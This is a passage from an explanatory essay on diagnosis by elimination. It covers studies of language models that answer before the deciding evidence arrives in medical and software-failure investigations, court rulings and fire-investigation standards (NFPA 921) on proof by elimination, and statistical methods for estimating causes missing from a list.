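| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 25% → 97% | 71% → 29% |

Perhaps reasoning at length about three findings can lead a model to a diagnosis they don't support. The experiment doesn't establish the cause, but it is a reason not to assume that a model that thinks for longer will also investigate for longer.

Feng and colleagues then retested each model on the cases it had answered early and wrongly, giving it the findings up to the deciding one in a new conversation. The models ranked the correct diagnosis first in 49–78% of these cases, depending on the model. So they could often reach the correct diagnosis from these findings, but had originally answered before receiving them all.

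A ranking can differ from the answer a model submits, so the researchers also reran every case in which the model had answered early, rightly or wrongly, and blocked it from answering before the deciding finding. Between 33% and 51% of these cases changed from wrong to right, and only 2–6% from right to wrong. But the program that blocked early answers used annotations to determine when the evidence was sufficient, a signal that doctors and engineers don't get.

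Simply telling a model to wait longer could do harm. DeepSeek-V4-Flash and the two Kimi models reached the end of 31–37% of cases without answering. In a later experiment, Claude Opus 4.8 left 60% of cases unanswered. When Feng and colleagues shuffled the findings that came before the deciding one, the outcome changed in 29–53% of cases.

They propose a more selective control, in which the same model reviews a diagnosis in a separate context before the system submits it. The model explains which findings favour the diagnosis over the alternatives and quotes them exactly from the patient's record. It can also consult notes on how to tell similar diseases apart. If it finds a gap, the system waits for more evidence.

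This raised accuracy by 12 to 51 percentage points across five models. Claude Opus 4.8 gained the most, going from 34% to 85%, mainly because it now left only 8% of cases unanswered. The review checks a diagnosis against the nine others on the list but doesn't test whether all ten might be wrong.

### When one diagnosis is not enough

In Feng's cases, the search could safely end once the findings had singled out one diagnosis, but that is too soon for a patient with several diseases. In one case from Braitsch and colleagues, an 81-year-old man had both a relapsed bone-marrow cancer and a second marrow disease caused by earlier treatment. Two of the models whose reasoning the researchers published stopped at the first.

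*CLIMB*, the benchmark in which GPT-5.6 tended to find only the condition the consultation began with, tests this systematically. Six models interviewed simulated patients with one to four conditions, asking each patient up to 20 questions. None found the exact set of conditions in more than 10% of interviews. The models listed more diagnoses for patients with more conditions but asked hardly any more questions.

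When the researchers made GPT-5.6 continue to 20 questions and checked its working diagnosis after each, the extra questions mostly added wrong diagnoses. By the end it had found on average 1.3 of two conditions, 1.4 of three and 1.9 of four. These results suggest that stopping early is only part of the problem.

Part of the problem was GPT-5.6's choice of questions. On a matched set of patients with respiratory illness, it asked more questions than a simple decision tree but learned less from each. It also had difficulty using the evidence. Even when given the tree's evidence or the patient's full record, it identified fewer complete sets than a statistical classifier did. The comparison favours the classifier, because it had been fitted to this kind of simulated patient, but it shows that the record held enough information to identify more of them.

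GPT-5.6 found the second condition in 51% of cases when the opening complaint included two symptoms that both conditions could cause, compared with 37% when those symptoms fit only the first. It still named both conditions in only 32% of cases, up from 27%. Similarly, an agent that has found a slow database may need a reason to keep checking the traffic.

These results seem to conflict with Feng's, where more evidence corrected many errors, but the tasks differ. Feng's models received the deciding finding without having to ask for it, and needed to make only one diagnosis. The models in *CLIMB* had to choose useful questions and track several diagnoses at once.

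### Early stopping in software investigations

Engineers investigating a failure usually leave most of the data unread because there is far too much of it. Riddell and colleagues ran 48,000 simulated investigations with six open-weight models to compare three ways of working. In the first, the model received all the alerts and a map of the system, and answered at once. In the second, it looked up one thing at a time and decided what to do next. In the third, it wrote a plan and then carried it out.

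Their catalogue of reasoning failures has separate entries for fixating early on one hypothesis, relying on evidence too weak to support the conclusion, and failing to revise a claim after later evidence contradicts it. GPT-5 labelled these failures in 3,073 investigations, and two of the researchers checked 30 and found close agreement.

Riddell and colleagues report that some of the failures predict whether the final answer is correct. An operator could use such a label as a reason to distrust a report. The label would not prove that early fixation caused the error, since a hard incident can make a model more likely both to fixate and to be wrong.

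Scoring only the named fault doesn't show whether a model investigated properly. In the step-by-step mode, the small model Qwen 3 (4B) used its tools to explore the system map in only 23% of investigations, while most other models nearly always did. On the easier of the two systems, its top three guesses included the correct location and type of fault 29% of the time, almost as often as the much larger Llama 3.3's, at 31%. But its guesses included a route for the failure that was possible on the map in only 2% of cases, compared with 73% for Llama 3.3.

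Longer investigations did not reliably produce better diagnoses, and answering at once often worked as well as looking things up. When they had to write and follow a plan, two of the smaller models failed to finish 77% and 87% of the time. Removing the records of calls between services often improved accuracy, apparently because they were bulky and distracted the models from other connections. The models are old and small by current standards, so the exact figures matter less than the observation that more steps and more data can each make a diagnosis worse.

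A program can also end the search for the model. In *Free to Look, Free to Reason*, Bi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared hand-built agents, in which researchers had fixed part of the investigation in advance, with simple set-ups that left the model free. One of these gave the model a broad package of evidence and asked for an answer in a single call. Another let it query the raw data, and a third was Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, which writes its own analysis programs. All worked on the same 90 failures from eight public collections.

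With three mid-priced models, the simple set-ups ranked a true root cause first in 65–77% of cases. The five hand-built agents did so in 16–53% of cases, and methods without a language model in 6–39%. Picking at random would be right in 5.5%.

One failure in an online shop shows what a fixed procedure can miss. The log of the shopping-cart service recorded 43 refused connections to the inventory service in the period before the incident and 609 during it. Messages reporting a successful stock check fell from 3,205 to none. The single-call set-up cited these lines and correctly identified the inventory service as the cause.

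FoA, the best of the hand-built agents, chooses its steps from written procedures. If the procedure that matches an incident has no step for reading logs, FoA never reads them. More careful reasoning by the model can't correct this, because the person who wrote the procedure has already decided which evidence the model will get.

One weakness of the comparison is that Bi and colleagues had to rebuild three of the five agents, including FoA, from published descriptions, and the originals may work better. On the 17 cases with the most kinds of data, FoA did as well as Codex, so a fixed procedure can work when it covers the relevant evidence. The single-call set-up also shows that freedom to investigate isn't essential, since a program chose its evidence too, but the package had to contain the deciding log lines.

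More reasoning effort changed accuracy by a few percentage points at most, but took up to seven times as long. The effect on accuracy was much smaller than in Feng's medical cases, possibly because these agents could look at all the data from the start and did not have to decide whether to wait for it.

### Three ways to miss the true cause

A diagnosis can be wrong because the list of candidates never included the true cause, because nobody tested one of the candidates, or because the search ended before the deciding evidence arrived. The final answer looks the same in each case, but the three mistakes need different fixes.

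In the outage, the agent never listed the expired certificate. More queries about the causes it did list could have shown that all four were wrong, but would not necessarily have led it to the certificate. It needed another candidate, from the operator, a manual or a record of past failures. The exam questions with the correct option deleted create only this kind of error.

The agent could instead have listed the certificate but never checked its expiry date. GPT-OSS 20B made this kind of mistake when it named both the double hit and the test for it, then treated the missing result as negative. A rule that every candidate needs its own test, with "not tested" allowed as a result, would have exposed the gap. FoA can fail in the same way if the only test that would reveal a fault is in the logs.

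An investigator can also stop before the deciding evidence arrives, even when testing the right candidates in a sensible order. Feng's models had the correct diagnosis available throughout but often answered a few findings too soon. The agent in the outage also stopped too early. After the ping, it could have run a simple query on the database. If the query had worked normally, the last of its four candidates would have looked doubtful too, and the agent would have had reason to suspect that its list was incomplete.

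One investigation can contain more than one of these errors. Kimi K2 Thinking didn't mention leukaemia as a possibility, and it stopped before the blood count. The blood count would have corrected both errors, because leukaemia cells in the result would have added the disease to the list of candidates. Further evidence can supply a missing candidate, but only if the test can reveal something the investigator wasn't looking for. A search of the release log can't do this for causes other than releases, because releases are all it can show.

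A reviewer needs more than the final report to tell the errors apart. The record of the investigation should show when each candidate first appeared, which test was relevant to it, what the result was, and which available tests the agent had not run when it stopped. Some errors will still fit none of the three descriptions. In one part of *CLIMB*, GPT-5.6 had the complete patient records and a list of candidates, with no evidence left to collect, but it named the exact set of conditions in only 11–21% of cases.

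## How courts and fire investigators treat proof by elimination

Courts often have to decide what caused a loss when the evidence that would settle the question is gone, for example because the ship sank or the fire consumed whatever started it. Each side attacks the other's explanation, and a judge who rejects one can feel obliged to accept the other. English judges and American fire investigators have both adopted rules against accepting an explanation only because the alternatives were rejected, and both accept that an inquiry may end without establishing the cause.

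### The Popi M

The leading English case is *Rhesa Shipping Company S.A. v Edmunds (Popi M)*, which lawyers call *The Popi M* after the ship. The House of Lords, then the country's highest court, decided it in 1985. The ship was 26 years old and badly run down when it left Rouen in July 1978, carrying sugar to Yemen. On 5 August, in calm water off Algeria, the sea poured into the engine room through a hole in the port side. The ship could have stayed afloat with only the engine room flooded, but an engineer failed to close a watertight door completely and some valves were out for maintenance, so two holds flooded too. The crew escaped, and the ship sank in deep water that evening.

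The water had clearly come in through a hole, but nobody knew what had made it. The owners claimed on a policy that covered "perils of the sea" and suggested that a submarine had struck the ship, though no one had seen or detected one. The insurers suggested that the worn plating had failed in a particular way. After a 12-day hearing, the trial judge, Mr Justice Bingham, rejected the insurers' explanation. He had seven reasons for thinking a collision with a submarine extremely improbable, but he accepted it as the more likely cause.

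*Nulty & Ors v Milton Keynes Borough Council* (2013), a later Court of Appeal case about a fire, quotes the judge's description of the choice. He was left with either a submarine or wear and tear "by a mechanism which remains in doubt". The second option was a kind of catch-all, covering every way old plating can fail except the one he had ruled out. He preferred the submarine to all of those ways combined, although he had found that the ship's plating was generally wasted.

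The House of Lords reversed the decision. Lord Brandon thought Bingham had followed Sherlock Holmes's maxim that once we rule out everything impossible, what is left must be true, "however improbable". He gave three reasons why a trial judge should not:

1. A judge does not always have to choose between the two sides' accounts. The judge can find that the side with the burden of proof has not proved its case.
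2. The maxim applies only when all the relevant facts are known, so that the judge can properly eliminate every explanation but one. Here the water was too deep for a diver to examine the hole.
3. A judge must be satisfied that an event is more likely than not to have happened. It makes no sense to find the same event extremely improbable.

A court can find a cause "not proved" and still decide the case, because the burden of proof determines who loses. The owners had to show that a peril of the sea had sunk the ship, while the insurers did not have to prove any alternative. If the court was still in doubt after hearing all the evidence, the owners lost, but that did not establish that the plating had worn through.

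The appeal to common sense is weaker on its own. An event that seems very improbable at first can become almost certain once every alternative has been ruled out, but in this case they had not all been ruled out. An improbable explanation that remains after elimination can easily be less probable than the causes nobody has listed, as the database fault was in the outage calculation.

### A cigarette or a cable

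In April 2005 a fire broke out at a recycling centre near Milton Keynes. Michael Nulty, a self-employed electrical engineer, had been repairing a baling machine's control panel and was the only person working in the building that afternoon. Waste lay all over the floor because the night shift had gone home during a power cut without clearing up. The council sued Nulty, who died before the trial, and his insurer contested the claim.

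Both sides agreed that there were only three possible causes: a discarded cigarette, an electrical arc from a disused cable, and an intruder. The parties in a civil trial can thus settle the list by agreement, much as convention settles it in a puzzle. The judge then doesn't need to look for a fourth cause, though there may still have been one. The judge ruled out the intruder, leaving the cigarette and the arc.

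The cable had supplied a machine that left the site in 1996, and nobody had realised that it was still live. After the fire, investigators found that arcing had severed copper strands in two places. An arc could have started the fire, but the fire could also have damaged the cable and caused the arcs. By the time of the appeal, the insurer's theory required four things to have happened:

1. A rat gnawed through the cable's hard plastic insulation, although no one had evidence that rats can do this.
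2. During the power cut, someone moved the cable so that the bare section touched a metal tray.
3. When the power returned, an arc started a smouldering fire.
4. The cable stayed live for over half an hour, long enough for the flames to cause the other damage.

The trial judge called this a remote possibility. He also thought it unlikely that an experienced electrician trained as a firefighter would smoke among flammable waste where smoking was forbidden, and Nulty had always denied doing so. But because the other causes were very much less likely, the judge concluded that "in law the discarded cigarette becomes the probable cause".

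On appeal, Lord Justice Toulson held that there is no such rule of law. Eliminating the alternatives may persuade a judge that the remaining explanation is probably true, but it does not oblige the judge to accept it. The judge must consider all the evidence, including the gaps in it, and decide whether the explanation is more likely than not to be true, because elimination alone may identify only the least unlikely of the suggested causes.

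The council's barrister had defended the trial judge by arguing that if a closed list contains two possibilities, the more likely one must have a probability above 50%. Toulson called this approach "intrinsically unsound", partly because a past event either happened or did not, so nobody can properly give it a 25% chance. That objection is hard to accept, because doctors reasonably estimate the chance that a patient has already had a heart attack, and their estimate describes the state of the evidence.

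The barrister's arithmetic is correct for two causes that exclude each other, but its weak point is the assumption that no other cause is possible. Toulson came closer to this problem when he explained that, in *The Popi M*, the case for believing in the submarine was no stronger than the case for remaining agnostic. A calculation that divides all the probability between two named causes does not allow for agnosticism.

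The appeal still failed because the trial judge's findings supported his result without the supposed rule. The Court of Appeal distinguished between the improbability of a remarkable series of physical coincidences, which the cable theory required, and that of Nulty, a smoker alone in the building, once acting out of character, which was all the cigarette theory required.

Some evidence also pointed to Nulty. In an interview, police told him that a cigarette end had turned up near where he had been working, and asked for a DNA sample. He replied that he had pushed rubbish out of the way and could have touched the cigarette end. The trial judge found this answer curious, and the council argued that people clearing rubbish rarely pick up single cigarette ends with bare hands.

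The trial judge also counted against Nulty a note in which he wrongly claimed to have pointed out the cable to an investigator the day after the fire. Toulson gave the note no weight, because an innocent man would be just as keen to blame the cable. The same reasoning weakens the DNA answer, since an innocent man might also worry about traces on rubbish he had moved. Toulson described the circumstantial evidence as compelling, but much of its force came from Nulty's presence and the weakness of the cable theory.

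### Elimination among plausible causes

English courts accept elimination when the remaining explanation is plausible. In *Kiani v Land Rover* (2006), Lord Justice Waller saw no false logic in discounting the much less likely of two unlikely possibilities and concluding that the other was probable. The trial judge in Nulty's case had quoted this passage in bold type. Toulson read it as describing a conclusion that a judge may reach on the facts, and did not reject it.

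*Datec v UPS* (2007) concerned packages of computer processors that disappeared while in a courier company's care. Nobody had seen a theft, but the House of Lords accepted that an employee had probably stolen them. Theft is a common way for small, valuable goods to vanish, whereas a collision with a submarine, the cause proposed in *The Popi M*, rarely sinks a cargo ship. Lord Mance still warned that going through the possibilities one by one can identify only the "least unlikely" cause.

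In *Ide v ATB Sales* (2008), a cyclist claimed that he fell because his handlebar broke. The supplier argued that he lost control and that the fall broke the handlebar. The judge rejected the supplier's account and accepted the cyclist's, and the Court of Appeal upheld the decision. Neither account was improbable to begin with, and together they covered nearly every possibility, because the handlebar must have broken either before the fall or as a result of it.

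The facts of the Court of Appeal case *Grunwick Processing Lab Ltd v Perera* (2012) are closer to pure elimination. Srimal Perera had worked for about 20 years as a chemist at a photographic laboratory that produced flakes of pure silver as a by-product. He sued a jeweller for the price of silver he had supplied. The jeweller's solicitors wrote to the laboratory, which concluded that the silver was its own and sued Perera. The laboratory's records showed no loss, nobody could say how he had removed the silver, and no one had ever suspected him of stealing.

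The trial judge found that Perera had stolen the silver, and the Court of Appeal agreed. Only electrolysis produces silver in flake form, and the laboratory used electrolysis. The flakes were therefore evidence that the silver came from the laboratory, as well as evidence against most other sources. Theft by an employee with access was also not improbable, so the finding did not require the "however improbable" part of Holmes's maxim.

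The clean records did little to help Perera because the laboratory's bookkeeping would not have revealed the loss. The missing silver came to about 4% of what the laboratory produced in that period.

Perera was also better placed than anyone to supply a missing explanation, because he knew where he had got the silver. He withdrew some of his explanations, and the judge rejected the others. People do lie for other reasons, but his failure to name an innocent source was some evidence that there wasn't one. The insurers of the *Popi M* had no private knowledge of what made the hole, so their failure to explain it was only weak evidence that a submarine had caused it.

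### Unexplained infant deaths

In a criminal trial the prosecution must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt, so proof by elimination has to meet a higher standard. Three of Angela Cannings's babies died suddenly, in 1989, 1991 and 1999. In 2002 a jury convicted her of murdering two of them. No one had seen her harm a child, and the medical findings did not establish that she had. The prosecution relied heavily on experts who considered three natural deaths in one family too rare to be credible.

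The Court of Appeal quashed the convictions and explained why in *R v Cannings* (2004). The judges contrasted two ways of reasoning about such deaths. One is to look for each known natural cause and, if none fits, to treat the rarity of the deaths as strong evidence of deliberate harm. The other is to treat deaths with no known cause as unexplained. The court preferred the second, and noted that doctors might one day explain deaths that they could not yet account for.

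The first approach requires a complete list of natural causes, which medicine doesn't have. An inherited disorder that nobody has identified could make a second and third death in the same family much more likely than the rarity argument assumes. It is also very rare for a mother to kill three children, so a jury would need to compare two rare explanations. It can't do that from the absence of a known illness alone.

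The judges concluded that prosecutors should usually not proceed when a case rests almost entirely on a serious disagreement between reputable experts, with no other strong evidence of guilt. The same court limited this principle in *R v Kai-Whitewind* (2005). It upheld a mother's conviction because the post-mortem findings gave the jury specific evidence to weigh, even though the experts disagreed about their meaning.

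### NFPA 921 and negative corpus

American fire investigators rely on NFPA 921, a guide from the National Fire Protection Association. To determine a cause under the guide, an investigator has to identify an ignition source, the first fuel that caught fire and the circumstances that brought the two together. The investigator first works out where the fire began, then considers the possible ignition sources in that area. This shortens the list, because a house contains dozens of things that could start a fire, while the corner of a room may contain only two.

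The Superior Court of New Jersey's *State of New Jersey v. Ronal Ordonez-Lima* (2024) reproduces the guide's main passages on elimination. According to the guide, elimination is an integral part of the scientific method, provided that the investigator uses reliable data to disprove each rejected hypothesis. The guide also describes a misuse, which some investigators call negative corpus, in which an investigator names an ignition source that no evidence supports because they believe they have ruled out every other source. This practice is inconsistent with the scientific method, according to the guide, because "it generates untestable hypotheses".

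Suppose a fire began in a corner that held only a heater and an extension cord. An investigator who finds the cord intact and the heater's thermostat fused has eliminated the cord and found evidence that the heater was the cause. Now suppose both are intact, and the investigator concludes that someone lit the fire with a match and took the matchbook away. No examination of the corner could refute this, because if it were true, there would be nothing there to find.

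NFPA 921 requires the investigator to report the cause as undetermined when every hypothesis has failed or when two or more remain. If every hypothesis has failed, either the true cause was not on the list or the investigator wrongly rejected it, and the guide doesn't allow the investigator to go back and choose the least bad candidate. The American Academy of Forensic Sciences' *Factsheet for NFPA 921* states that the investigator can identify a cause only if exactly one hypothesis survives testing against all the data and the principles of fire science. That hypothesis must pass the test itself, and the investigator cannot accept it merely because the others failed.

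As an exception, when a fire leaves no trace of its ignition source, an investigator may infer how it started from other data, if the inference fits all the known facts. The guide's examples include a fire that someone saw or recorded as it began, and a laboratory-confirmed flammable liquid whose presence has no innocent explanation.

The ban on negative corpus is fairly recent. Smith (2012) credits the 2011 edition of NFPA's *Guide for Fire and Explosion Investigations* with finally rejecting the practice, and reports that some investigators still relied on it heavily. The New Jersey court quoted the 2021 edition, which the 2024 edition (NFPA, 2023) has since replaced. North Yorkshire Fire and Rescue Service's *Investigation methodology* cites the 2024 edition and tells investigators to record the result as "undetermined" when they cannot discount competing theories.

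### The fire in Trenton

Before dawn on Christmas Day 2021, a fire in a row house in Trenton, New Jersey, killed two residents. Prosecutors charged Ronal Ordonez-Lima with murder and arson. His sister and brother-in-law lived in the house, and prosecutors alleged that the brother-in-law had hit him during an argument the evening before. Surveillance video showed Ordonez-Lima alone on the front porch, where he smoked a cigarette and tossed it towards the street. Seconds after he allegedly left, a small light flickered and flames rose at the base of the front door.

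Detective Anthony Sturchio, who had not examined the scene at the time, reviewed the evidence and concluded by elimination that someone had set the fire deliberately with a flame. He ruled out a discarded cigarette because the fire had grown too fast, a mechanical fault because the porch held no machinery, a chemical accident because no one had found chemicals there, and an electrical fault because investigators at the scene had reported no sign of one.

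The investigators did not have sound grounds for ruling out an electrical fault. Wires ran up both sides of the front door, next to the sill where the fire began. The investigators had looked at them, but Sturchio knew of no laboratory analysis, and he agreed that a visual check was not a scientific test. The defence's expert, Vytenis Babrauskas, testified that only a metallurgical laboratory can reliably tell whether such wiring was faulty. The Superior Court of New Jersey found that Sturchio had no proper basis for relying on his colleagues' conclusion, and that his opinion on arson therefore failed too.

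The court then considered what would follow if all the rejections had been sound. Babrauskas explained that a match or lighter cannot ignite a solid wooden doorsill, even a decayed one, any more than it can ignite a log, so something else had to catch fire first. Sturchio thought that a flame had met "available combustibles" on the porch, but he did not identify any, even with a photograph from a few months earlier. The videos showed nobody carrying a container of liquid.

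The phrase "available combustibles" covers whatever would make the theory true, so no particular finding could count against it. Sturchio admitted that his conclusion involved some speculation. The court held that he had used negative corpus.

The prosecutors pointed out that a piece of debris had tested positive for gasoline. But firefighters had moved debris to the pavement, and Sturchio did not know where this piece had come from or whether it was connected to the fire. The prosecutors also invoked the exception for fires recorded as they began. The court rejected this because the low-resolution videos did not show what had caught fire, how it had caught fire, or Ordonez-Lima lighting anything.

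The court therefore barred Sturchio from testifying that the fire was deliberate or that he had eliminated every accidental cause, but it let him testify that the fire had started near the doorsill. Prosecutors could still use the video and the evidence of a quarrel against Ordonez-Lima. The timing in the video is suggestive, and a jury can weigh it without an expert. The detective's opinion would have lent scientific authority to an inference that his methods did not support.

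### Courts that allow other methods

American courts disagree about how far NFPA 921 binds an expert. The New Jersey judge cited decisions, including *Russell v. Whirlpool* (2012) and *People v. Perkins* (2023), which held that the guide describes a reliable method but not the only one. Under the guide, investigators may depart from its procedures if they can justify it. But an expert who claims to follow the guide must apply it properly. Sturchio had accepted it as the required standard, so the judge did not have to decide whether another method would have been good enough.

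Some courts treat an expert's rejection of possible causes separately from the expert's conclusion about the actual cause. In *Pekarek v. Sunbeam Products* (2008), a judge allowed an expert to testify that a breaker panel and a candle had not caused a fire, but not to name an electric blanket as the cause, because the expert had not reached that conclusion by a reliable method. A report can likewise state which causes an investigator has excluded without presenting the remaining one as established.

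Other courts have accepted elimination as support for the conclusion itself. *Establishing the Cause of a Fire Through the Process of Elimination*, by the law firm Cozen O'Connor, describes a dispute between the insurer Zurich and O.W. Taylor. The court held that experts may use elimination when they have clearly defined where the fire began, and that doing so was not negative corpus. Expert Witness Profiler's *Fire Investigation Expert's Opinion on Damage to the Residence Admitted* (2025) reports a Florida case in which an expert had excluded every source of heat except a Patio Shield, a mosquito repeller that the homeowner said was the only energised device in use on the balcony where the fire began. Elimination makes a much stronger case when the remaining candidate is a known device in a small area than when it is an unknown flame on an unknown fuel.

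New Jersey courts have not applied the rule consistently. *State of New Jersey v. Paul Caneiro* (Superior Court of New Jersey, 2025) concerns a 2018 house fire in Colts Neck, where four people were dead, some shot and others stabbed. Detective Joseph Cordoma concluded that someone had deliberately lit a slow fire in a basement storage closet. The court, in a different county and under a different judge, admitted his opinion.

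The investigation was stronger than the one in Trenton in that Cordoma had examined the scene himself and an electrical engineer from the federal agency that investigates arson had ruled out an electrical cause. There were also signs that someone had prepared the house. A camera had recorded a person outside at about 3 a.m., shortly before the power went off. The door of the electrical panel lay on the ground, and the internet line had been cut.

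Other parts of Cordoma's reasoning seem closer to what the Trenton judge had rejected. He ruled out accidental and natural causes because he found no evidence for either. He could not rule out a deliberate fire because there was a broken bottle of alcohol in the closet, but being unable to rule out a deliberate fire is much weaker than having evidence of one. The court relied on all the evidence, including evidence from outside the closet.

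The defence's expert, Christopher Wood, also objected that the burn patterns fitted either a slow fire or a quick one, so nobody could tell from the patterns alone how fast the fire had grown. The judge replied that Cordoma had other evidence about the timing and that a jury could weigh the experts' disagreement. That is reasonable for the speed of the fire, but a court that sends every disagreement to the jury would give little effect to the rule that two surviving hypotheses mean "undetermined".

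### Could strict rules protect arsonists?

An arsonist can carry a lighter away, and the fire can destroy whatever it first ignited. Requiring physical evidence of both would make some deliberate fires impossible to prove through an expert. Some fire officials also believe that the guide, NFPA 921, has made investigators too cautious. NFPA Journal (2020) reports that fire marshals' organisations complained of a disproportionate number of fires classified as "undetermined", which made national statistics less accurate. One reason was that people filling in the reports feared challenges based on the guide. Its committee responded by adding a section about such reports to the 2017 edition.

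The complaint shows that investigators can use "undetermined" to avoid criticism. Choosing it without testing the candidate causes is also a mistake. But fire statistics and criminal trials need different standards, because a wrong entry in a national database slightly distorts a total, while a wrong expert opinion can send someone to prison for an accidental fire.

Babrauskas and Wood both helped to write the guide, but the committee list in NFPA's *Agenda* (2023) also includes insurers, manufacturers, fire marshals, prosecutors and the federal agency whose engineer assisted Cordoma. Their involvement is therefore not a good reason to dismiss the guide as a defence lawyers' document.

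Prosecutors can sometimes prove arson without an expert's opinion on the cause. The judge in the Trenton case noted that the law requires proof beyond reasonable doubt, not scientific certainty, and that other courts have allowed arson cases to rest entirely on circumstantial evidence. In *Michigan Millers v. Benfield* (1998), a federal appeals court agreed that an expert's elimination-based opinion was inadmissible, but still let the insurer argue arson before a jury because there was enough other evidence of motive, opportunity and a deliberate fire. When such evidence is missing, some arsonists will escape conviction, as some guilty people do under any rule that protects the innocent.

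### Evidence for the survivor itself

The English judges were deciding whether a party had proved its case, and the NFPA committee was setting out how to test a hypothesis, but they arrived at much the same rule. The explanation that remains after the others are ruled out still needs evidence of its own, meaning evidence that would be less likely if the true cause were something else, including something nobody had listed. Perera's silver flakes meet this standard well, but the hole in the *Popi M* does not, because failed plating would leave a hole too.

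The evidence for the remaining explanation need not be physical or direct. A plausible explanation needs less evidence than an improbable one, which is why the courts could accept an unseen theft but not an unseen submarine. If the evidence is too weak, a judge can find the case not proved, and an investigator can report the cause as undetermined. Neither finding means the explanation is false. A submarine may have struck the *Popi M*, and an investigator could still find out by recovering the hull. An AI agent's report should also allow "undetermined" as a conclusion.

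## Estimating how much a list has missed

An agent that is allowed to report "undetermined" has to decide when to do so, based partly on how likely it is that the true cause is missing from its list. The agent can sometimes replace its guess of 0.10 with an estimate based on a record of past incidents or a second search for causes.

### Causes seen only once

Suppose the operator has a record of 40 past incidents, and six of the causes in it appear exactly once. The Good–Turing estimate of the probability that the next incident has a cause not yet in the record is

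P(new cause) ≈ M₁ / n,

where n is the number of incidents and M₁ the number of causes seen exactly once. Here it is 6/40, or 0.15. Statisticians call the total probability of everything not yet seen the missing mass.

We can see why the causes seen once matter by leaving out each incident in turn and checking whether the other 39 include its cause. For six of the 40 incidents they do not, so each would have been new to someone who had seen only the rest. *The Statistical Compass* (2026) traces the idea to Ronald Fisher and two colleagues, who used counts of rarely seen species to study the unseen part of an animal population, and to I. J. Good's 1953 work.

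If the agent's list includes every cause in the record, 0.15 can replace the guess of 0.10. This lowers the probability of a database fault after three perfect eliminations from 0.33 to 0.24. If the list leaves out some recorded causes, the agent must add their share of past incidents to the 0.15. The estimate is also rough, since three causes seen only once would have given 0.08 and nine would have given 0.23.

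The method fails when the next incident comes from a different population from the recorded ones. Suppose the record covers five months and the shop's security certificate lasts six. No incident in the record could have come from an expired certificate, but one next month could. Moving to a new hosting company would cause the same problem on a larger scale.

A badly kept record can also make the estimate too low. If earlier investigators blamed a familiar cause whenever they had ruled out the others, the record contains too few rare causes.

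Good–Turing gives a probability, not a number of causes. The statistician Anne Chao's formula estimates the number of unseen causes as at least

M₁(M₁ − 1) / [2(M₂ + 1)],

where M₂ is the number of causes seen exactly twice. If four causes in the record appear twice, the result is 30/10, so at least three causes have yet to appear. Spangher, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models*, use this formula to estimate how many useful fragments of a prompt their search has not found. They stress that it errs on the low side.

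### The overlap between two searches

Without a record of past incidents, an operator can have two people list possible causes independently and compare the lists. This is capture–recapture, which ecologists use to count animals by marking the ones they catch and seeing how many turn up in a second catch. If the lists have n₁ and n₂ entries and share m, the estimated total is

N ≈ n₁ × n₂ / m.

Suppose one search lists eight causes, a second lists six, and four are on both lists. The second search found half of the first one's causes. If it also found half of all the causes, its six are half the total, so there are about 12. The two searches found ten different causes between them, so about two are missing.

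Software engineers have long used the method to estimate how many defects remain after an inspection, according to *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026). The paper also gives Chapman's version of the formula, (n₁ + 1)(n₂ + 1)/(m + 1) − 1, which corrects for small counts and gives 11.6 in this example.

False entries inflate the estimate. If the second list also had two causes that could not have taken the shop down, the estimate would be 8 × 8 / 4, or 16. Language models often propose such causes, so someone has to remove them before counting.

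The searches must also be independent. If researchers ask a model only for hypotheses it has not yet given, as He and colleagues do, the lists share no entries and the formula gives no finite total.

### Two runs of one model

An operator who runs the same model twice is more likely to underestimate how many items were missed, because both runs tend to find the easy items and miss the hard ones. *GUITAR-Bench* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides data for checking this. The researchers planted 95 defects in 20 web applications and had AI agents look for them by using the applications as a person would.

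DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash searched all the applications four times. On average, one run found 20 of the planted defects and two runs together found about 28, so two runs shared about 12. The capture–recapture estimate of the total is therefore about 33, roughly a third of the true number. The four runs together found 34, more than the estimated total. The same happened with GLM-5.3-Flash, for which the estimate is about 40 and four runs found 43.

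A better agent could have found most of the missing defects, since Claude Code with Opus 5.5 found 69. The true number of defects was also higher than 95. Wang and colleagues checked 20 of that agent's reports that matched no planted defect, and 11 described real defects that were in the applications before any were planted.

A model can miss every problem of a certain type. In *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0* (2026), the security company Snyk tested language models on JavaScript code. Claude Opus 4.6 found all the known flaws of some types, such as SQL injection, and none of others, such as insecure transport. Snyk's own scanner defined which flaws counted, so comparing the models with the scanner favours the scanner. If two runs of a model list the same eight flaws and both miss every flaw of another type, the estimated total is 8 × 8 / 8, or eight, and nothing appears to be missing.

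Using different models helps, but not enough to make the searches independent. In *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (Dong, 2026), models reviewed 110 faulty programs. One model flagged 10.7% of them in a single reading and 30.0% over eight readings. Twenty readings by three families of models raised the total to 48.2%, but also flagged 36% of the correct programs. Forty readings by six families still left 32 of the faulty programs unflagged. Two models acting as raters judged that in 25 of those 32 the specification did not settle what the program should do, so not all of the 32 were blind spots.

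Other studies show that different models often make the same mistake. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared pairs of models on questions that both got wrong. The two models chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time in one set of results and 60% in another, about double or more what the study's baselines predict. More accurate models agreed on their errors more often.

In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that failed a question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, less than the best single model's 90.5%. Yet at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions. Some of those correct answers were probably lucky guesses, but the result suggests that an operator should pool the models' candidate answers instead of keeping only the most common one.

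Readers cannot tell from the estimate itself that the searches were too alike. In *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, Theodoro (2026) simulated three incomplete lists and calculated a range that should contain the true total 95% of the time. It did so when each list lost items independently. When losses were a fifth higher for items that one of the lists could never contain, the range contained the true total only 19% of the time, although it was barely wider. Theodoro notes that the method always needs an assumption about dependence between the lists that cannot be checked from the data.

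The second search should therefore work differently from the first, for example by going through a manual or asking an engineer who has not seen the model's list. If both lists come from language models, it is safer to treat the estimated total as a minimum.

### When no candidate fits the evidence

Evidence that is very unlikely under every candidate, as in the urn example, is another sign of an incomplete list. To check for it, an investigator can calculate for each candidate h

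p(h) = P(evidence at least this unusual | h),

and suspect the list if even the largest of these values is small. The words "at least this unusual" are necessary because detailed evidence is improbable under any cause. The exact times in a server log, for instance, would be extremely unlikely even under the true one.

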